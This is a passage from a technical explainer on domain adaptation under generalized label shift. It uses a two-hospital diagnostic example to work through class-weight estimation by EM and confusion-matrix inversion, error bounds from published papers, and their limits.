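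|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R=1$, $s=a$ | 1.8 | 22.5% to 64.8% | 2.88 | 5.0% to 3.6% | 0.72 |
| $R=1$, $s=b$ | 0.2 | 22.5% to 7.2% | 0.32 | 5.0% to 0.4% | 0.08 |
| $R=0$, $s=a$ | 1.0 | 2.5% to 4.0% | 1.60 | 20.0% to 8.0% | 0.40 |
| $R=0$, $s=b$ | 1.0 | 2.5% to 4.0% | 1.60 | 20.0% to 8.0% | 0.40 |

For a healthy patient with $R=1$ and $s=a$, the ratio is $1.6 \times 1.8 = 2.88$. In every row the healthy ratio is four times the diseased one, because the class weights are 1.6 and 0.4.

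This result needs more than sufficiency at the source. In a modified example, among target scans with $R=1$, 90% of the healthy patients' scans but only 50% of the diseased patients' scans have style $a$. The source is unchanged and $R$ still satisfies GLS, but the healthy ratio is now 7.2 times the diseased one in the first row and 0.8 times in the second, so FJS fails. The unlabelled target scans would not reveal this failure, because they would look exactly the same if 88% of all scans with $R=1$ had style $a$ regardless of diagnosis.

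*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) describes FJS more intuitively, using the ratio of an input's frequency in one class to its frequency in another. For any two classes, FJS allows this ratio to change between the domains only by a factor that is the same for every input. With GLS and sufficiency, the factor is 1. In the original example, the combination $R=1$, $s=a$ is 4.5 times as common among healthy patients as among diseased ones at both hospitals (45% against 10%, and 81% against 18%).

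As a result, the usual correction of predicted probabilities for label shift remains valid on the raw inputs, even though label shift itself fails:

$$P_T(y\mid x) = \frac{w_y\,P_S(y\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_S(j\mid x)}.$$

The factor $U(x)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. For a patient with $R=1$, the probability of being healthy rises from 0.818 at the source to 0.947 at the target, whatever the style.

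### Where factorizable joint shift goes further

He and colleagues construct a case of FJS that GLS with sufficiency does not cover. The task is to predict people's health from their wealth. The target is the whole population and the source is a hospital's patients, among whom unhealthy people and rich people are over-represented. The ratio factorises by construction. But the distribution of health is different at every level of wealth, so a sufficient representation has to preserve wealth exactly, and it then preserves the shift as well. (A constant map would still satisfy the 2020 definition.)

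They tested several methods on synthetic data from this example, measuring the average negative log-likelihood on the target, where lower is better. A model trained on the source alone scored 0.765, and the GLS-based training of Tachet des Combes and colleagues scored 0.772. The method He and colleagues propose for FJS scored 0.626, close to the 0.600 of a model trained on target labels. This is a single artificial data set designed to satisfy their assumption, so it shows that GLS can fail when labels are uncertain, but not how often.

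He and colleagues also prove that FJS implies GLS when the input determines the class, and conclude that assuming GLS is "quite safe" for tasks such as recognising objects. Their proof uses the true labelling function as the representation. Assuming GLS is safe in this case only because it holds automatically, but a user still has to find the representation.

### What unlabelled target inputs can determine

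FJS alone is too permissive without target labels. He et al. point out that setting $V(y)=1$ and $U(x)$ to the ratio of the input densities always reproduces the target input distribution. This is the covariate shift explanation, and it ignores any change in how common the classes are. To steer their method away from it, they limit the number of different values $U$ can take.

Tasche's 2022 paper contains a stronger result for two classes. If the inputs carry some information about the class but none determines it with certainty, then for every target disease rate strictly between 0% and 100%, exactly one factorizable joint shift (FJS) fits the observed target inputs. If we assume only FJS, we therefore can't use the scans to rule out any of these rates. In the worked example, covariate shift implies a rate of 35% and GLS implies 20%, and both fit the target scans perfectly.

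GLS with sufficiency removes this freedom by fixing the constant factor at 1. Equivalently, $U(X)$ must average 1 over the source cases of each class. This holds in the example because the values 1.8 and 0.2 are equally common among source scans with $R=1$, so they average 1, and $U$ is always 1 for the other scans.

### Estimating proportions without a representation

The constraint on $U$ is the same whichever sufficient representation satisfies GLS. In *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, Tasche (2026) therefore suggests that it might make sense not to look for the representation at all. One could instead estimate the target's class proportions from the original features by expectation-maximization (EM), an iterative method that Saerens and colleagues had developed for label shift:

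1. Train a classifier on the source to estimate $P_S(y\mid x)$, and take the source proportions as the first guess for the target.
2. Correct each target patient's predicted probabilities for the current guess, using the formula above.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target patients to obtain a new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

In the worked example, with exact probabilities and unlimited data, the estimated disease rate falls from 50% to 35.2%, 27.7% and 24.0% in the first three rounds and converges to the true 20%. The first update gives the same estimate as assuming covariate shift, so stopping there would leave the estimate 15.2 percentage points too high.

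Tasche's argument requires that every kind of target case also occurs in the source, which he calls "a rather strong assumption". It holds in the example because the source hospital has scans in both styles. If that hospital had never used style $a$, $R$ would still satisfy GLS, but the source would contain no information about $P_S(y\mid x)$ for most target scans, so a network would have to extrapolate. This is the usual situation with a new scanner and the main reason for learning a representation. The suggestion is more promising when familiar kinds of scan only become more or less common.

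Tasche expects sufficiency to hold at least approximately, because representation learning tries to preserve predictive power. This is reasonable for the source, where training can use labels to penalise a loss of predictive power, but less so for the target. Estimating the class proportions does not require sufficiency at the target, because EM uses each scan $x$ only to compute $P_S(y\mid x)$. If $Z$ is sufficient at the source, these probabilities are a function of $Z$ and so also satisfy GLS. In the modified example, where style depends on the diagnosis at the target, EM still finds the correct rate of 20%, but the diagnoses of individual patients are less accurate. The corrected probability of being healthy is 0.947 for everyone with $R=1$, while the true values are 0.970 for style $a$ and 0.783 for style $b$.

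The source probabilities also have to be well calibrated, which Tasche describes as the main challenge when the labels are classes. Suppose that the classifier is underconfident and gives scans with $R=1$ a 0.7 probability of being healthy instead of 0.82, and scans with $R=0$ a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.11. It still ranks the patients correctly and makes the same diagnoses at the source. But EM drives the estimated disease rate at the target to zero, because these probabilities imply that even an entirely healthy population would produce fewer normal-looking scans than the 76% observed.

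Even with correct probabilities, more than one label distribution may fit the target inputs. Tasche proves that no round of EM makes this fit worse, but not that the estimates always converge. In his numerical example, the label is real-valued and the feature takes only two values. From three different starting points, EM matched the target feature distribution almost perfectly but arrived at three clearly different label distributions. The same can happen in classification if there are more classes than the features can distinguish.

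EM may also converge to proportions that do not reproduce the target inputs. Tasche argues that this does not matter for predicting classes as long as the constraint on $U$ holds. This holds in the worked example, where the estimated disease rate is correct even though the fitted model implies that half of the target scans have style $a$, when in fact 80% do. Under ordinary label shift, a poor fit would be a warning that the assumption had failed, but under GLS it could equally come from a harmless change of style.

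## What the assumption guarantees about error

Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if a representation satisfies GLS and a classifier uses only its features, the classifier's error rate on its worst source class limits its combined error on the source and target domains. Measuring that rate requires only source labels.

Let $e_y$ be the share of class $y$ that the classifier gets wrong. Under GLS, as noted earlier, this share is the same in both domains. Weighting each class by how common it is gives

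$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T = \sum_y e_y\,\big[P_S(y) + P_T(y)\big] \;\le\; 2\max_y e_y.$$

The inequality replaces every class's error rate with the largest one, and each set of proportions sums to one. This is Theorem 3.2 of the 2020 paper.

In the running example, the classifier misclassifies 10% of healthy patients and 20% of diseased patients. Its error is 15% at the source hospital and $0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 12\%$ at the target. The two errors sum to 27%, which is below the bound of 40%.

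The paper calls the largest class error the "balanced error rate", a term that usually means the average over classes. The average would not work here, because it is 15% in the example, but if 90% of target patients were diseased, the target error would be 19% and the joint error would be 34%, more than twice the average.

The same reasoning bounds the target error more tightly than the theorem does. The target error is a weighted average of the class error rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them, 20%, whatever the disease rate. Subtracting the source error from the theorem's 40% gives a looser bound of 25%. If the class weights are known, the target error can be calculated exactly as $\sum_y w_y P_S(y)\,e_y$, which is 12%.

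Any classifier that uses a constant feature map has a worst-class error of 100%. The theorem's bound is then vacuous, so it does not falsely suggest that the classifier's error is low.

### When the classes match only approximately

Real training never matches the classes exactly. The error rates within each class can then differ between domains, so write them as $e^S_y$ and $e^T_y$. The change in overall error splits into two sums:

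$$\varepsilon_T - \varepsilon_S = \sum_y \big[P_T(y) - P_S(y)\big]\,e^S_y \;+\; \sum_y P_T(y)\,\big[e^T_y - e^S_y\big].$$

The first sum comes from the change in class proportions, and the second from changes in accuracy within classes. Under GLS the second sum is zero. In the running example the first sum is $0.3 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = -0.03$.

Theorem 3.1 of Tachet des Combes and colleagues limits the size of each sum. For $k$ classes,

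$$|\varepsilon_S - \varepsilon_T| \;\le\; \sum_y |P_S(y) - P_T(y)| \cdot \max_y e^S_y \;+\; 2(k-1)\,\Delta_{CE}.$$

The conditional error gap, $\Delta_{CE}$, is the largest difference between the source and the target in how often the classifier gives any one wrong answer for any one true class.

The first factor is the $L_1$ distance between the class proportions, which is twice their total variation distance. For the two hospitals it is 0.6, so the first term is $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, four times the true gap of 0.03. Most of the excess comes from adding the absolute values of the two classes' contributions ($0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09$), which have opposite signs. The proof then replaces the healthy error rate with the diseased one, which raises the total to 0.12.

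A small change to the proof avoids both losses. The differences in class proportions sum to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every $e^S_y$ leaves the first sum unchanged. If that constant is the midpoint between the largest and smallest error rates, the first sum is at most the total variation between class proportions times the difference between those two rates. For the two hospitals this bound is $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$, which equals the true gap. Under GLS, a classifier that is equally accurate on every class would have no gap.

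The second term can also be reduced to $(k-1)\Delta_{CE}$, because each class has $k-1$ possible wrong answers and the frequency of each changes by at most $\Delta_{CE}$. The published proof has an extra factor of two because it mixes source and target error rates in adjustable proportions and replaces both proportions with 1 before setting one of them to zero.

*Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) proves a version without this factor. It also averages the largest change in each class over the target's classes, so a change in a rare class has little effect. The theorem allows for classes that occur in only one domain by adding the classifier's errors on them. If 5% of target patients have a disease absent from the source hospital's data, and the classifier has no "unknown" output, these errors add 0.05. GLS cannot help with these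 patients because the source data has no examples of their disease to match them with.

Suppose that a new scanner makes some healthy patients look ill, so the false alarm rate at the target is 20% instead of 10%. The target error rises to 20%, 5 points above the source error. $\Delta_{CE}$ is 0.1, which makes the second term 0.20. Theorem 3.1 then bounds the gap between the two errors by $0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32$, which guarantees only that the target error is at most 47%.

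### Why splitting the error by class is more informative

Zhao and colleagues had split the target error differently. Their upper bound adds the source error, a distance between the pooled feature distributions, and a distance between the labelling functions, which give the probability of disease for each feature value. At the two hospitals, this sum can be the same for a perfect representation and a harmful one:

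- If the features encode every patient's true diagnosis, the source error and the labelling distance are zero, and the pooled distance is 0.3. The bound is 30%, but the target error is zero.
- If alignment has moved 300 of the 800 healthy target patients in among the diseased, the pooled distance is zero. Everyone at the source who looks diseased is diseased, but only 40% of those at the target are. This difference of 0.6 affects half of the patients, so the labelling distance is 0.3. The bound is again 30%, and so is the target error.

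Theorem 3.1 distinguishes the two cases only by its second term, because the worst-class source error is zero in both. The second term is zero for the perfect representation and 0.75 for the harmful one, under which 37.5% of healthy target patients get the wrong diagnosis.

Luo and Ren (2022), in *Generalized Label Shift Correction via Minimum Uncertainty Principle*, proved that the labelling term is smaller when each class matches than when only the pooled features match. They concluded that the error is always smaller too, but this does not follow, because the pooled distance can cancel the advantage, as it does here.

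*Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) also combines a pooled feature distance with a labelling term, and analyses how the labelling term depends on mismatches in class proportions and class-conditional distributions. Its pooled distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. A hospital can estimate this distance from unlabelled scans, but the labelling term depends on diagnoses from the target domain.

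The advantage of the theorem by Tachet des Combes and colleagues is that matching the classes lowers the conditional error gap without raising another term. They present the absence of an unknown labelling function as an advantage, but the conditional error gap is just as unknown.

### Bounds that become empty with many classes

Office-Home, a standard benchmark, has 65 classes of everyday objects, so the second term of Theorem 3.1 is $128\,\Delta_{CE}$. This term exceeds 1 when $\Delta_{CE}$ is above $1/128$, or about 0.8%. The bound then gives no information, because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

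This requirement is very strict. Office-Home has 15,500 images in four domains, an average of about 60 per class in each domain, so a single image changes a class's measured error rate by about 1.7 percentage points. Without the unnecessary factor of two, the threshold is $1/64$, or 1.6%, which is still smaller than the change from one image.

Even with ten classes, the bound is vacuous once $\Delta_{CE}$ exceeds $1/18$, or 5.6%. When DANN adapted from the reduced USPS digits to MNIST, it classified 26.3% of the target's 3s as 5s. The bound would be vacuous unless the network had also classified more than 20% of the source's 3s as 5s. The network's target error was about 13%.

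The theorem's bound can be far larger than the actual change in error, because it multiplies the largest change in any confusion rate by a factor that grows with the number of classes. Suppose that 65 classes are equally common in both domains and the classifier is perfect on the source. On the target, its only mistake is to label 10% of one class as one other class. The error rises by 0.15 percentage points, while the bound is 1,280 percentage points.

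### A bound that averages over classes

Theorem 2 of Luo and Ren avoids this by averaging. It also allows the source to be reweighted by any class weights $w$ and covers any loss between 0 and some maximum $M$. If $\varepsilon_S^w$ is the average loss on the reweighted source and $P_S^w(Y)$ are its class proportions, then

$$|\varepsilon_S^w - \varepsilon_T| \;\le\; 2M\Big[d_{TV}\big(P_S^w(Y),\,P_T(Y)\big) + \overline{d}_{TV}\Big].$$

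Here $\overline{d}_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the source and target feature distributions of a class, averaged over classes. The theorem averages with either the reweighted source proportions or the target proportions, whichever gives the smaller result.

The bound follows from changing the reweighted source into the target in two stages, first the class proportions and then the features within each class. The total variation between the joint distributions is at most the sum of these two changes, which is the expression in brackets. The average of a loss between 0 and $M$ cannot change by more than $M$ times the total variation, so the factor of two is unnecessary here too.

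If the class weights are the true ones and GLS holds exactly, both terms are zero. The reweighted source and the target then have the same joint distribution of features and classes, so every classifier has the same average loss on both. In the running example, the error is 12% on both the reweighted source and the target.

The same equality holds for losses that weight errors by their medical consequences. If a missed disease counts as 10 units and a false alarm as 1, the average loss per patient is 1.05 at the source and 0.48 at the target. Reweighting the source also gives 0.48. Theorem 2 does not cover cross-entropy, the usual training loss, because cross-entropy has no maximum. The equality under exact GLS does not require the loss to have a maximum.

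The table compares the bounds without reweighting. For Theorem 2, it uses the distributions of predictions instead of features, as Luo and Ren do in their comparison. The last column adds the average change in class error, $\sum_y P_T(y)\,|e^T_y - e^S_y|$, to the modified first term from above.

| Case | True gap | Theorem 3.1 | Luo and Ren's Theorem 2 | Spread of errors plus average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
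| Two hospitals, GLS holds | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Two hospitals, more false alarms at the target | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 65 equal classes, one new confusion | 0.0015 | 12.8 | 0.0031 | 0.0015 |

Theorem 3.1 gives a tighter bound than Theorem 2 when the change in class proportions dominates, because it multiplies that change by the worst-class error, which is small for an accurate classifier. Theorem 2 is tighter when there are many classes and the mismatch within them dominates.

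Luo and Ren argue that their conditional term is strictly smaller when there are more than two classes. In one step, they overlook that the share of correct answers in a class can change by more than any single confusion does. If every confusion grows equally in every class, the two terms are equal. The weaker claim, that theirs is never larger, is correct.

Comparing predictions can give a different result from comparing features. Suppose the features identify the scanner perfectly, but the classifier ignores that information. The features of each class then do not overlap between the hospitals, so $\overline{d}_{TV}$ is 1 and Theorem 2 gives no useful bound. $\Delta_{CE}$ is still zero, because the predictions have not changed. Theorem 2 also holds when the representation is the prediction itself, but it then gives no direct guidance on how to train the features.

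Theorem 3.1 holds for any source distribution, so it also applies to the reweighted source, and reweighting does not favour either theorem. With the true weights, the first term of Theorem 3.1 is zero. In the case with more false alarms, the reweighted source error is 12% and the target error is 20%, a gap of 0.08. Theorem 3.1 bounds this gap by 0.20 and Theorem 2 bounds it by 0.16.

### In what sense GLS is necessary

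Luo and Ren describe their Theorem 3 as proving the "necessity" of GLS correction. It concerns the labelling functions of the two domains. Let $D$ be the domain of a case drawn from the mixture of the reweighted source and the target. The conditional mutual information $I(Z;D\mid Y)$ measures how much the features say about the hospital once the diagnosis is known, and it is zero exactly when GLS holds. If the two domains are equally likely, the theorem states that

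$$\text{disagreement between the labelling functions} \;\ge\; I(Z;D\mid Y), \qquad\text{provided that}\quad I(Y;D) \ge I(Z;D).$$

The condition requires the diagnosis to reveal at least as much about the hospital as the features do. Its role is clear from the chain rule for mutual information:

$$I(Y;D\mid Z) = I(Z;D\mid Y) + I(Y;D) - I(Z;D).$$

The left side measures how much the two hospitals' diagnoses differ for the same features. This is the disagreement in the theorem, except that it weights feature values differently. The condition ensures that the sum of the last two terms is not negative.

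The condition is demanding when the class weights are the true ones, although Luo and Ren call it mild. These weights give the source the target's class proportions, so $I(Y;D)$ is zero and the condition requires $I(Z;D)$ to be zero too. The reweighted source features must therefore already have exactly the same distribution as the target features.

Their Lemma 1 proves that the condition holds under GLS. But $I(Z;D\mid Y)$ is zero under GLS, so the theorem guarantees only that the disagreement is not negative. They also measured the mismatch within classes during training on Office-31, a benchmark of office objects, and found that it fell. The drop makes the condition more plausible but does not establish it, because even a small remaining mismatch can violate it.

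Without the condition, a classifier can diagnose every patient correctly even when GLS fails. Suppose the features consist of the true diagnosis and the scanner's style, and 50% of source scans and 90% of target scans have style $a$, whatever the diagnosis. A classifier that uses only the diagnosis makes no errors in either domain, and the labelling functions agree everywhere. GLS still fails, because the features of healthy patients are distributed differently at the two hospitals. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove a different converse, which derives GLS from low error but also requires the reweighted features to match.

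Labelling functions can also differ between domains without changing which prediction is most often correct. In the running example without reweighting, 89% of flagged patients are diseased at the source hospital and 67% at the target, so "diseased" is the more likely diagnosis for a flagged patient at both.

### The best classifier for the target

A Bayes classifier chooses the most probable class for each feature value, which gives the lowest error rate possible with those features. Proposition 4 of Luo and Ren states that the lowest possible errors on the reweighted source and the target differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between their joint distributions. Under GLS with the true class weights, this distance is zero, so the reweighted source and the target have the same Bayes classifier.

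The running example is more instructive if the features take three values. The percentages in the first two columns are the same at both hospitals, as GLS requires.

| Features | Share of healthy patients | Share of diseased patients | Probability of disease at the source | Probability of disease at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 20% | 18% | 5% |
| Borderline | 8% | 20% | 71% | 38% |
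| Abnormal | 2% | 60% | 97% | 88% |

The best classifier for the source flags borderline and abnormal patients, which gives the earlier accuracies of 90% and 80%. The best classifier for the target flags only abnormal patients, which reduces the number of wrong diagnoses among 1,000 target patients from 120 to 96. Training on the reweighted source would produce this classifier without any target labels.

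False alarms fall from 80 to 16, but missed diseases double from 40 to 80. The worst-class error rises from 20% to 40%, so the bound in Theorem 3.2 rises from 40% to 80% even though the target error has fallen. A hospital therefore has to decide whether it wants few errors overall or few in each class. If missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, it should give missed diseases more weight in the loss, which Proposition 4 allows.

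"Optimal" here means optimal only for the given features. Even a constant map has a Bayes classifier, and the proposition does not compare its error with the error achievable from the raw scans. In practice, training also chooses from a limited family of classifiers. Luo and Ren show that, under GLS correction, the gap between a classifier's target error and the lowest target error is no larger than the corresponding gap on the reweighted source.

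### What can be measured without target labels

A hospital can measure the worst-class source error on labelled source patients held out of training. It cannot observe the target's class proportions, but it may know them roughly from other records or estimate them from the classifier's predictions. Luo and Ren report total variation distances of 0.26 to 0.40 between source and target class proportions in twelve Office-Home tasks with artificially reduced source classes, but they could calculate these because the benchmark includes target labels.

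Estimating the class proportions from predictions relies on GLS, and if GLS fails, the estimated error can be too low. In the case with more false alarms, the classifier flags 32% of target patients. If the hospital assumes the source's flag rates of 10% for healthy and 80% for diseased patients, it solves $0.1 + 0.7p = 0.32$ and concludes that 31% of its patients are diseased. It would then expect a target error of 13%, but the true disease rate and error are both 20%.

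Computing the conditional error gap and the distances between class-conditional features requires target labels. During training, Luo and Ren substitute the classifier's own predictions, called pseudo-labels. These may help training, but they cannot be used to verify that the target error is low. If the predictions are treated as the true classes, the measured target error is zero by definition, even if the classifier misdiagnoses many patients.

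### Guarantees from finite samples

All the bounds so far concern the true distributions, not samples from them. For a representation and classifier that training has already fixed, a finite-sample version of the simplest guarantee follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed average can stray from the true one. Under exact GLS, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

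$$\varepsilon_T \;\le\; \max_y\left(\hat e_y + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{2n_y}}\right),$$

where $\hat e_y$ is the observed error rate on $n_y$ held-out source cases of class $y$. With 500 patients per class and observed error rates of 10% and 20%, the target error is at most 26% with 95% confidence. With 65 classes and 60 images in each, the allowance for chance alone is 24 percentage points.

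This guarantee holds regardless of how training found the representation, provided that the held-out cases were not used in training. It needs no target data, because under GLS the source error rates also apply to the target. The difficulty is the assumption that the learned representation satisfies GLS exactly, which no amount of source data can confirm.

Another problem with training on a reweighted source is that the weights are estimates. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) gives a finite-sample error bound for this training under ordinary label shift. The bound has a term for errors in the weights and a term for the limited number of source cases, and the second term depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is and how uneven the weights are. For the two hospitals, the average squared weight is $0.5 \times 1.6^2 + 0.5 \times 0.4^2 = 1.36$, so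 1,000 reweighted patients are equivalent to roughly $1{,}000/1.36 \approx 735$ unweighted ones. The bound also applies to a fixed representation that satisfies GLS, because its features then satisfy ordinary label shift, but not to a representation learned from the same data.

Errors in the weights can be the largest source of error. *Importance Weight Estimation and Generalization in Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2020) proves a bound on them that shrinks with the square root of both sample sizes and grows when the classifier confuses the classes. For the running example with 1,000 patients from each hospital, two of the bound's three terms add up to about 1.2 at 95% confidence. Assuming that the class proportions had not changed would give an error of 0.85 on the same scale. With 100,000 patients from each, the two terms fall to 0.12. The estimates are usually much better than the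 worst case the bound allows.

Results for learned representations make other assumptions:

- *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) bounds the target error of a fitted representation in terms of sample size. One version requires the fitted representation to be strictly sufficient. Another requires training to recover the true underlying features approximately, and lets their error affect the prediction through a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a feature error of 0.01 could contribute 0.1, times a constant. Both versions assume covariate shift, which does not hold at the two hospitals.
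- *Mapping conditional distributions for domain adaptation under generalized target shift* (2021) does not assume that the classes already match. It learns a map from source features to target features and bounds the target error by several terms, including the error on the mapped source and the Wasserstein distance between its pooled features and the target's. The bound takes the learned components as given, so it does not say how many patients are necessary to learn them.
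- Luo and Ren's 2022 paper proves that its estimate of the mismatch within classes converges to the true value as the samples grow. It uses all classes together, because estimating each class separately leaves few cases per class and multiplies the estimation error by the number of classes. But the true value is defined by target labels. With pseudo-labels, more data only make the estimate converge to the mismatch between the source's true classes and the target's predicted ones.

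None of these results guarantees that adversarial training on finite samples will find a representation that satisfies GLS.

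## Estimating class weights and training with them

A hospital without target labels cannot compare features class by class, so it cannot check whether GLS holds or train for it directly. But GLS also constrains the features pooled across classes, which the hospital can compare without target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use this constraint to estimate the class weights from the classifier's predictions and to train the representation with those weights.

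### The target as a reweighted source

Split the target features by class and replace each class's target distribution with its source distribution, as GLS allows. Then write the target's class proportions as $P_T(y) = w_y P_S(y)$:

$$p_T(z) = \sum_y P_T(y)\,p_T(z\mid y) = \sum_y P_T(y)\,p_S(z\mid y) = \sum_y w_y P_S(y)\,p_S(z\mid y).$$

The last sum is $p_S^w(z)$, the density of the reweighted source features. Under GLS, the target features therefore have the same distribution, which is Lemma 3.1 of the 2020 paper. A discriminator can compare the two distributions using source labels and unlabelled target scans.

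Using the true class weights reverses DANN's preference for wrong diagnoses. The reweighted source is 80% healthy and 20% diseased. Of the two earlier representations that allow perfect classification at the source hospital, one encodes every patient's true diagnosis. Its target features match those of the reweighted source exactly, so the best discriminator can only guess, and its loss is 1.386. The other representation places 300 healthy target patients among the diseased. Half of the target then looks diseased but only 20% of the reweighted source does, and the loss falls to 1.285. The feature extractor is trained to raise this loss, so training now favours the correct diagnoses.

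Lemma 3.1 gives a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Features can match the reweighted source overall while the wrong classes are paired.

### Calculating the weights from predictions

The same argument applies to any function of the features, including the predicted class $\hat Y = h(Z)$. For each possible prediction $i$, it gives

$$P_T(\hat Y=i) = \sum_j P_S(\hat Y=i,\,Y=j)\,w_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu = Cw.$$

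Each entry of the confusion matrix $C$ is the share of all source patients with a given predicted class (row) and true class (column). The vector $\mu$ contains the frequency of each predicted class in the target. By Lemma 3.2, the weights are $w = C^{-1}\mu$ if GLS holds and $C$ is invertible. Lipton and colleagues had derived this equation for a fixed classifier under ordinary label shift. They also require every target class to occur in the source, since computing the weight of a missing class would mean dividing by zero.

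At the source hospital, half the patients are healthy and the classifier is right about 90% of them, which gives an entry of 0.45. The other entries follow in the same way. At the target hospital, it calls 76% of patients healthy and flags 24%, so the equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{healthy}} \\ w_{\text{diseased}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.76 \\ 0.24 \end{pmatrix}.$$

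Adding the two rows gives $0.5w_{\text{healthy}} + 0.5w_{\text{diseased}} = 1$, so $w_{\text{healthy}} = 2 - w_{\text{diseased}}$. The second row then becomes $0.10 + 0.35w_{\text{diseased}} = 0.24$. This gives $w_{\text{diseased}} = 0.4$ and $w_{\text{healthy}} = 1.6$, which are the true weights. Multiplying $w_{\text{diseased}}$ by the source disease rate gives the target's disease rate of 20%.

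Epidemiologists have long used the two-class version to correct the results of imperfect tests. Lipton and colleagues learned of a 1966 forerunner only after submitting their paper. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a version from 1978:

$$\text{disease rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

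Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. For the two hospitals, the estimate is $(0.24 + 0.9 - 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 - 1) = 0.2$, as before.

Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected rate is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

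Estimates are more precise when the accuracies are measured on more patients. In the running example, with 1,000 target patients and 500 labelled source patients in each class, the same variance formula gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

### What the classifier has to provide

The weight equation holds even when the classifier is inaccurate, because $C$ already accounts for its errors. One can also compute both $C$ and $\mu$ by averaging the classifier's probabilities, calibrated or not, instead of its predicted classes, since the probabilities are also a function of the features.

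The underconfident classifier from the earlier example, where EM failed, shows the difference. It gives normal-looking scans a 0.7 probability of being healthy and all other scans 0.3. This probability averages 0.66 for healthy source patients, 0.38 for diseased source patients and 0.604 for the target. If $p$ is the target disease rate, then $0.66(1-p) + 0.38p = 0.604$, so $p = 0.2$. EM's estimate went to zero with the same probabilities because EM treated them as correct.

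Probabilities also help when a class is so rare in the source that the classifier never predicts it. The matrix of predicted classes then contains a row of zeros, so it has no inverse. Lipton and colleagues note that the matrix of average probabilities is invertible if the classifier still gives that class a higher probability when it is the true one.

A poor classifier makes the estimates noisier. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the weights shrinks as the samples grow, but it is inversely proportional to the square of $C$'s smallest singular value. This value is the smallest factor by which multiplying by $C$ can change a vector's length. When it is close to zero, very different weights produce almost the same predictions. It is 0.35 in the running example, and would be 0.5 for a perfect classifier and 0.1 for one that classified about 60% of each class correctly. The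 bound for the 60% classifier is therefore about 12 times the bound for the running example.

For a perfect classifier, the smallest singular value equals the share of the rarest source class. Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing between classifiers by this value, which requires only source data. Their bound also grows with the length of the true weight vector, so they advise making the source classes equally common when it is possible to choose which cases to label.

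### When accuracy changes between the hospitals

Suppose the new scanner has a larger effect than in the earlier example, and the classifier correctly classifies only 75% of healthy patients at the target. The disease rate is still 20%, so the classifier now flags $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 36\%$ of patients. Solving the equation with $\mu = (0.64, 0.36)$ gives weights of about 1.26 and 0.74, which imply a disease rate of 37%.

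Nothing about this solution looks wrong. It satisfies the equation exactly, both weights are positive, and the class proportions they imply add up to 100%. The table shows the same calculation for other accuracies on healthy target patients, with the accuracy on diseased patients kept at 80%.

| True accuracy on healthy target patients | Share flagged | Estimated disease rate | Target error expected under GLS | Actual target error |
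|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| 90% | 24% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| 75% | 36% | 37% | 14% | 24% |
| 60% | 48% | 54% | 15% | 36% |

With two classes, every flag rate between 10% and 80% corresponds to some disease rate, so only a rate outside this range would contradict the assumption. More generally, the equation has as many unknown weights as rows, so no row is left over to check the assumption. With the sample sizes above, the standard error of the 37% estimate is about 2.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 32% to 42% and excludes the true value. Larger samples would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

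Edwards and colleagues state the same requirement for the two-class formula, whose sensitivity and specificity must carry over to the population under study. In medicine, they often don't. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the COVID-19 epidemic, in which the share of positive cases changed along with treatment protocols, patients' ages and the virus itself.

This makes domain adaptation circular, because the weight equation is reliable only if the features satisfy GLS, but the weights are estimated in order to learn such features. A partial improvement in the features may be enough to make progress. Garg and colleagues compared weights estimated from adapted and unadapted classifiers on a benchmark of 14 datasets in which both the class proportions and the inputs within each class change. Adapted classifiers generally gave better estimates on image data,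 and did so on tabular data when the class proportions had changed a lot. On text, the unadapted classifier was often slightly better.

### Replacing inversion with a quadratic program

Sampling noise can push the weights from matrix inversion outside the possible range. Suppose a small clinic sees 40 patients and the classifier flags two of them, or 5%. This is below the 10% false alarm rate, so inversion gives weights of 2.14 and −0.14 and a disease rate of −7%. In training, a negative weight would reverse the sign of the loss and reward errors. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, but the class proportions implied by the remaining weights then add up to 107%.

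Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead look for the weights that fit the predictions best among those that are possible:

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\,\big\|\hat\mu - \hat C w\big\|_2^2 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w_y \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } y, \quad \sum_y w_y P_S(y) = 1.$$

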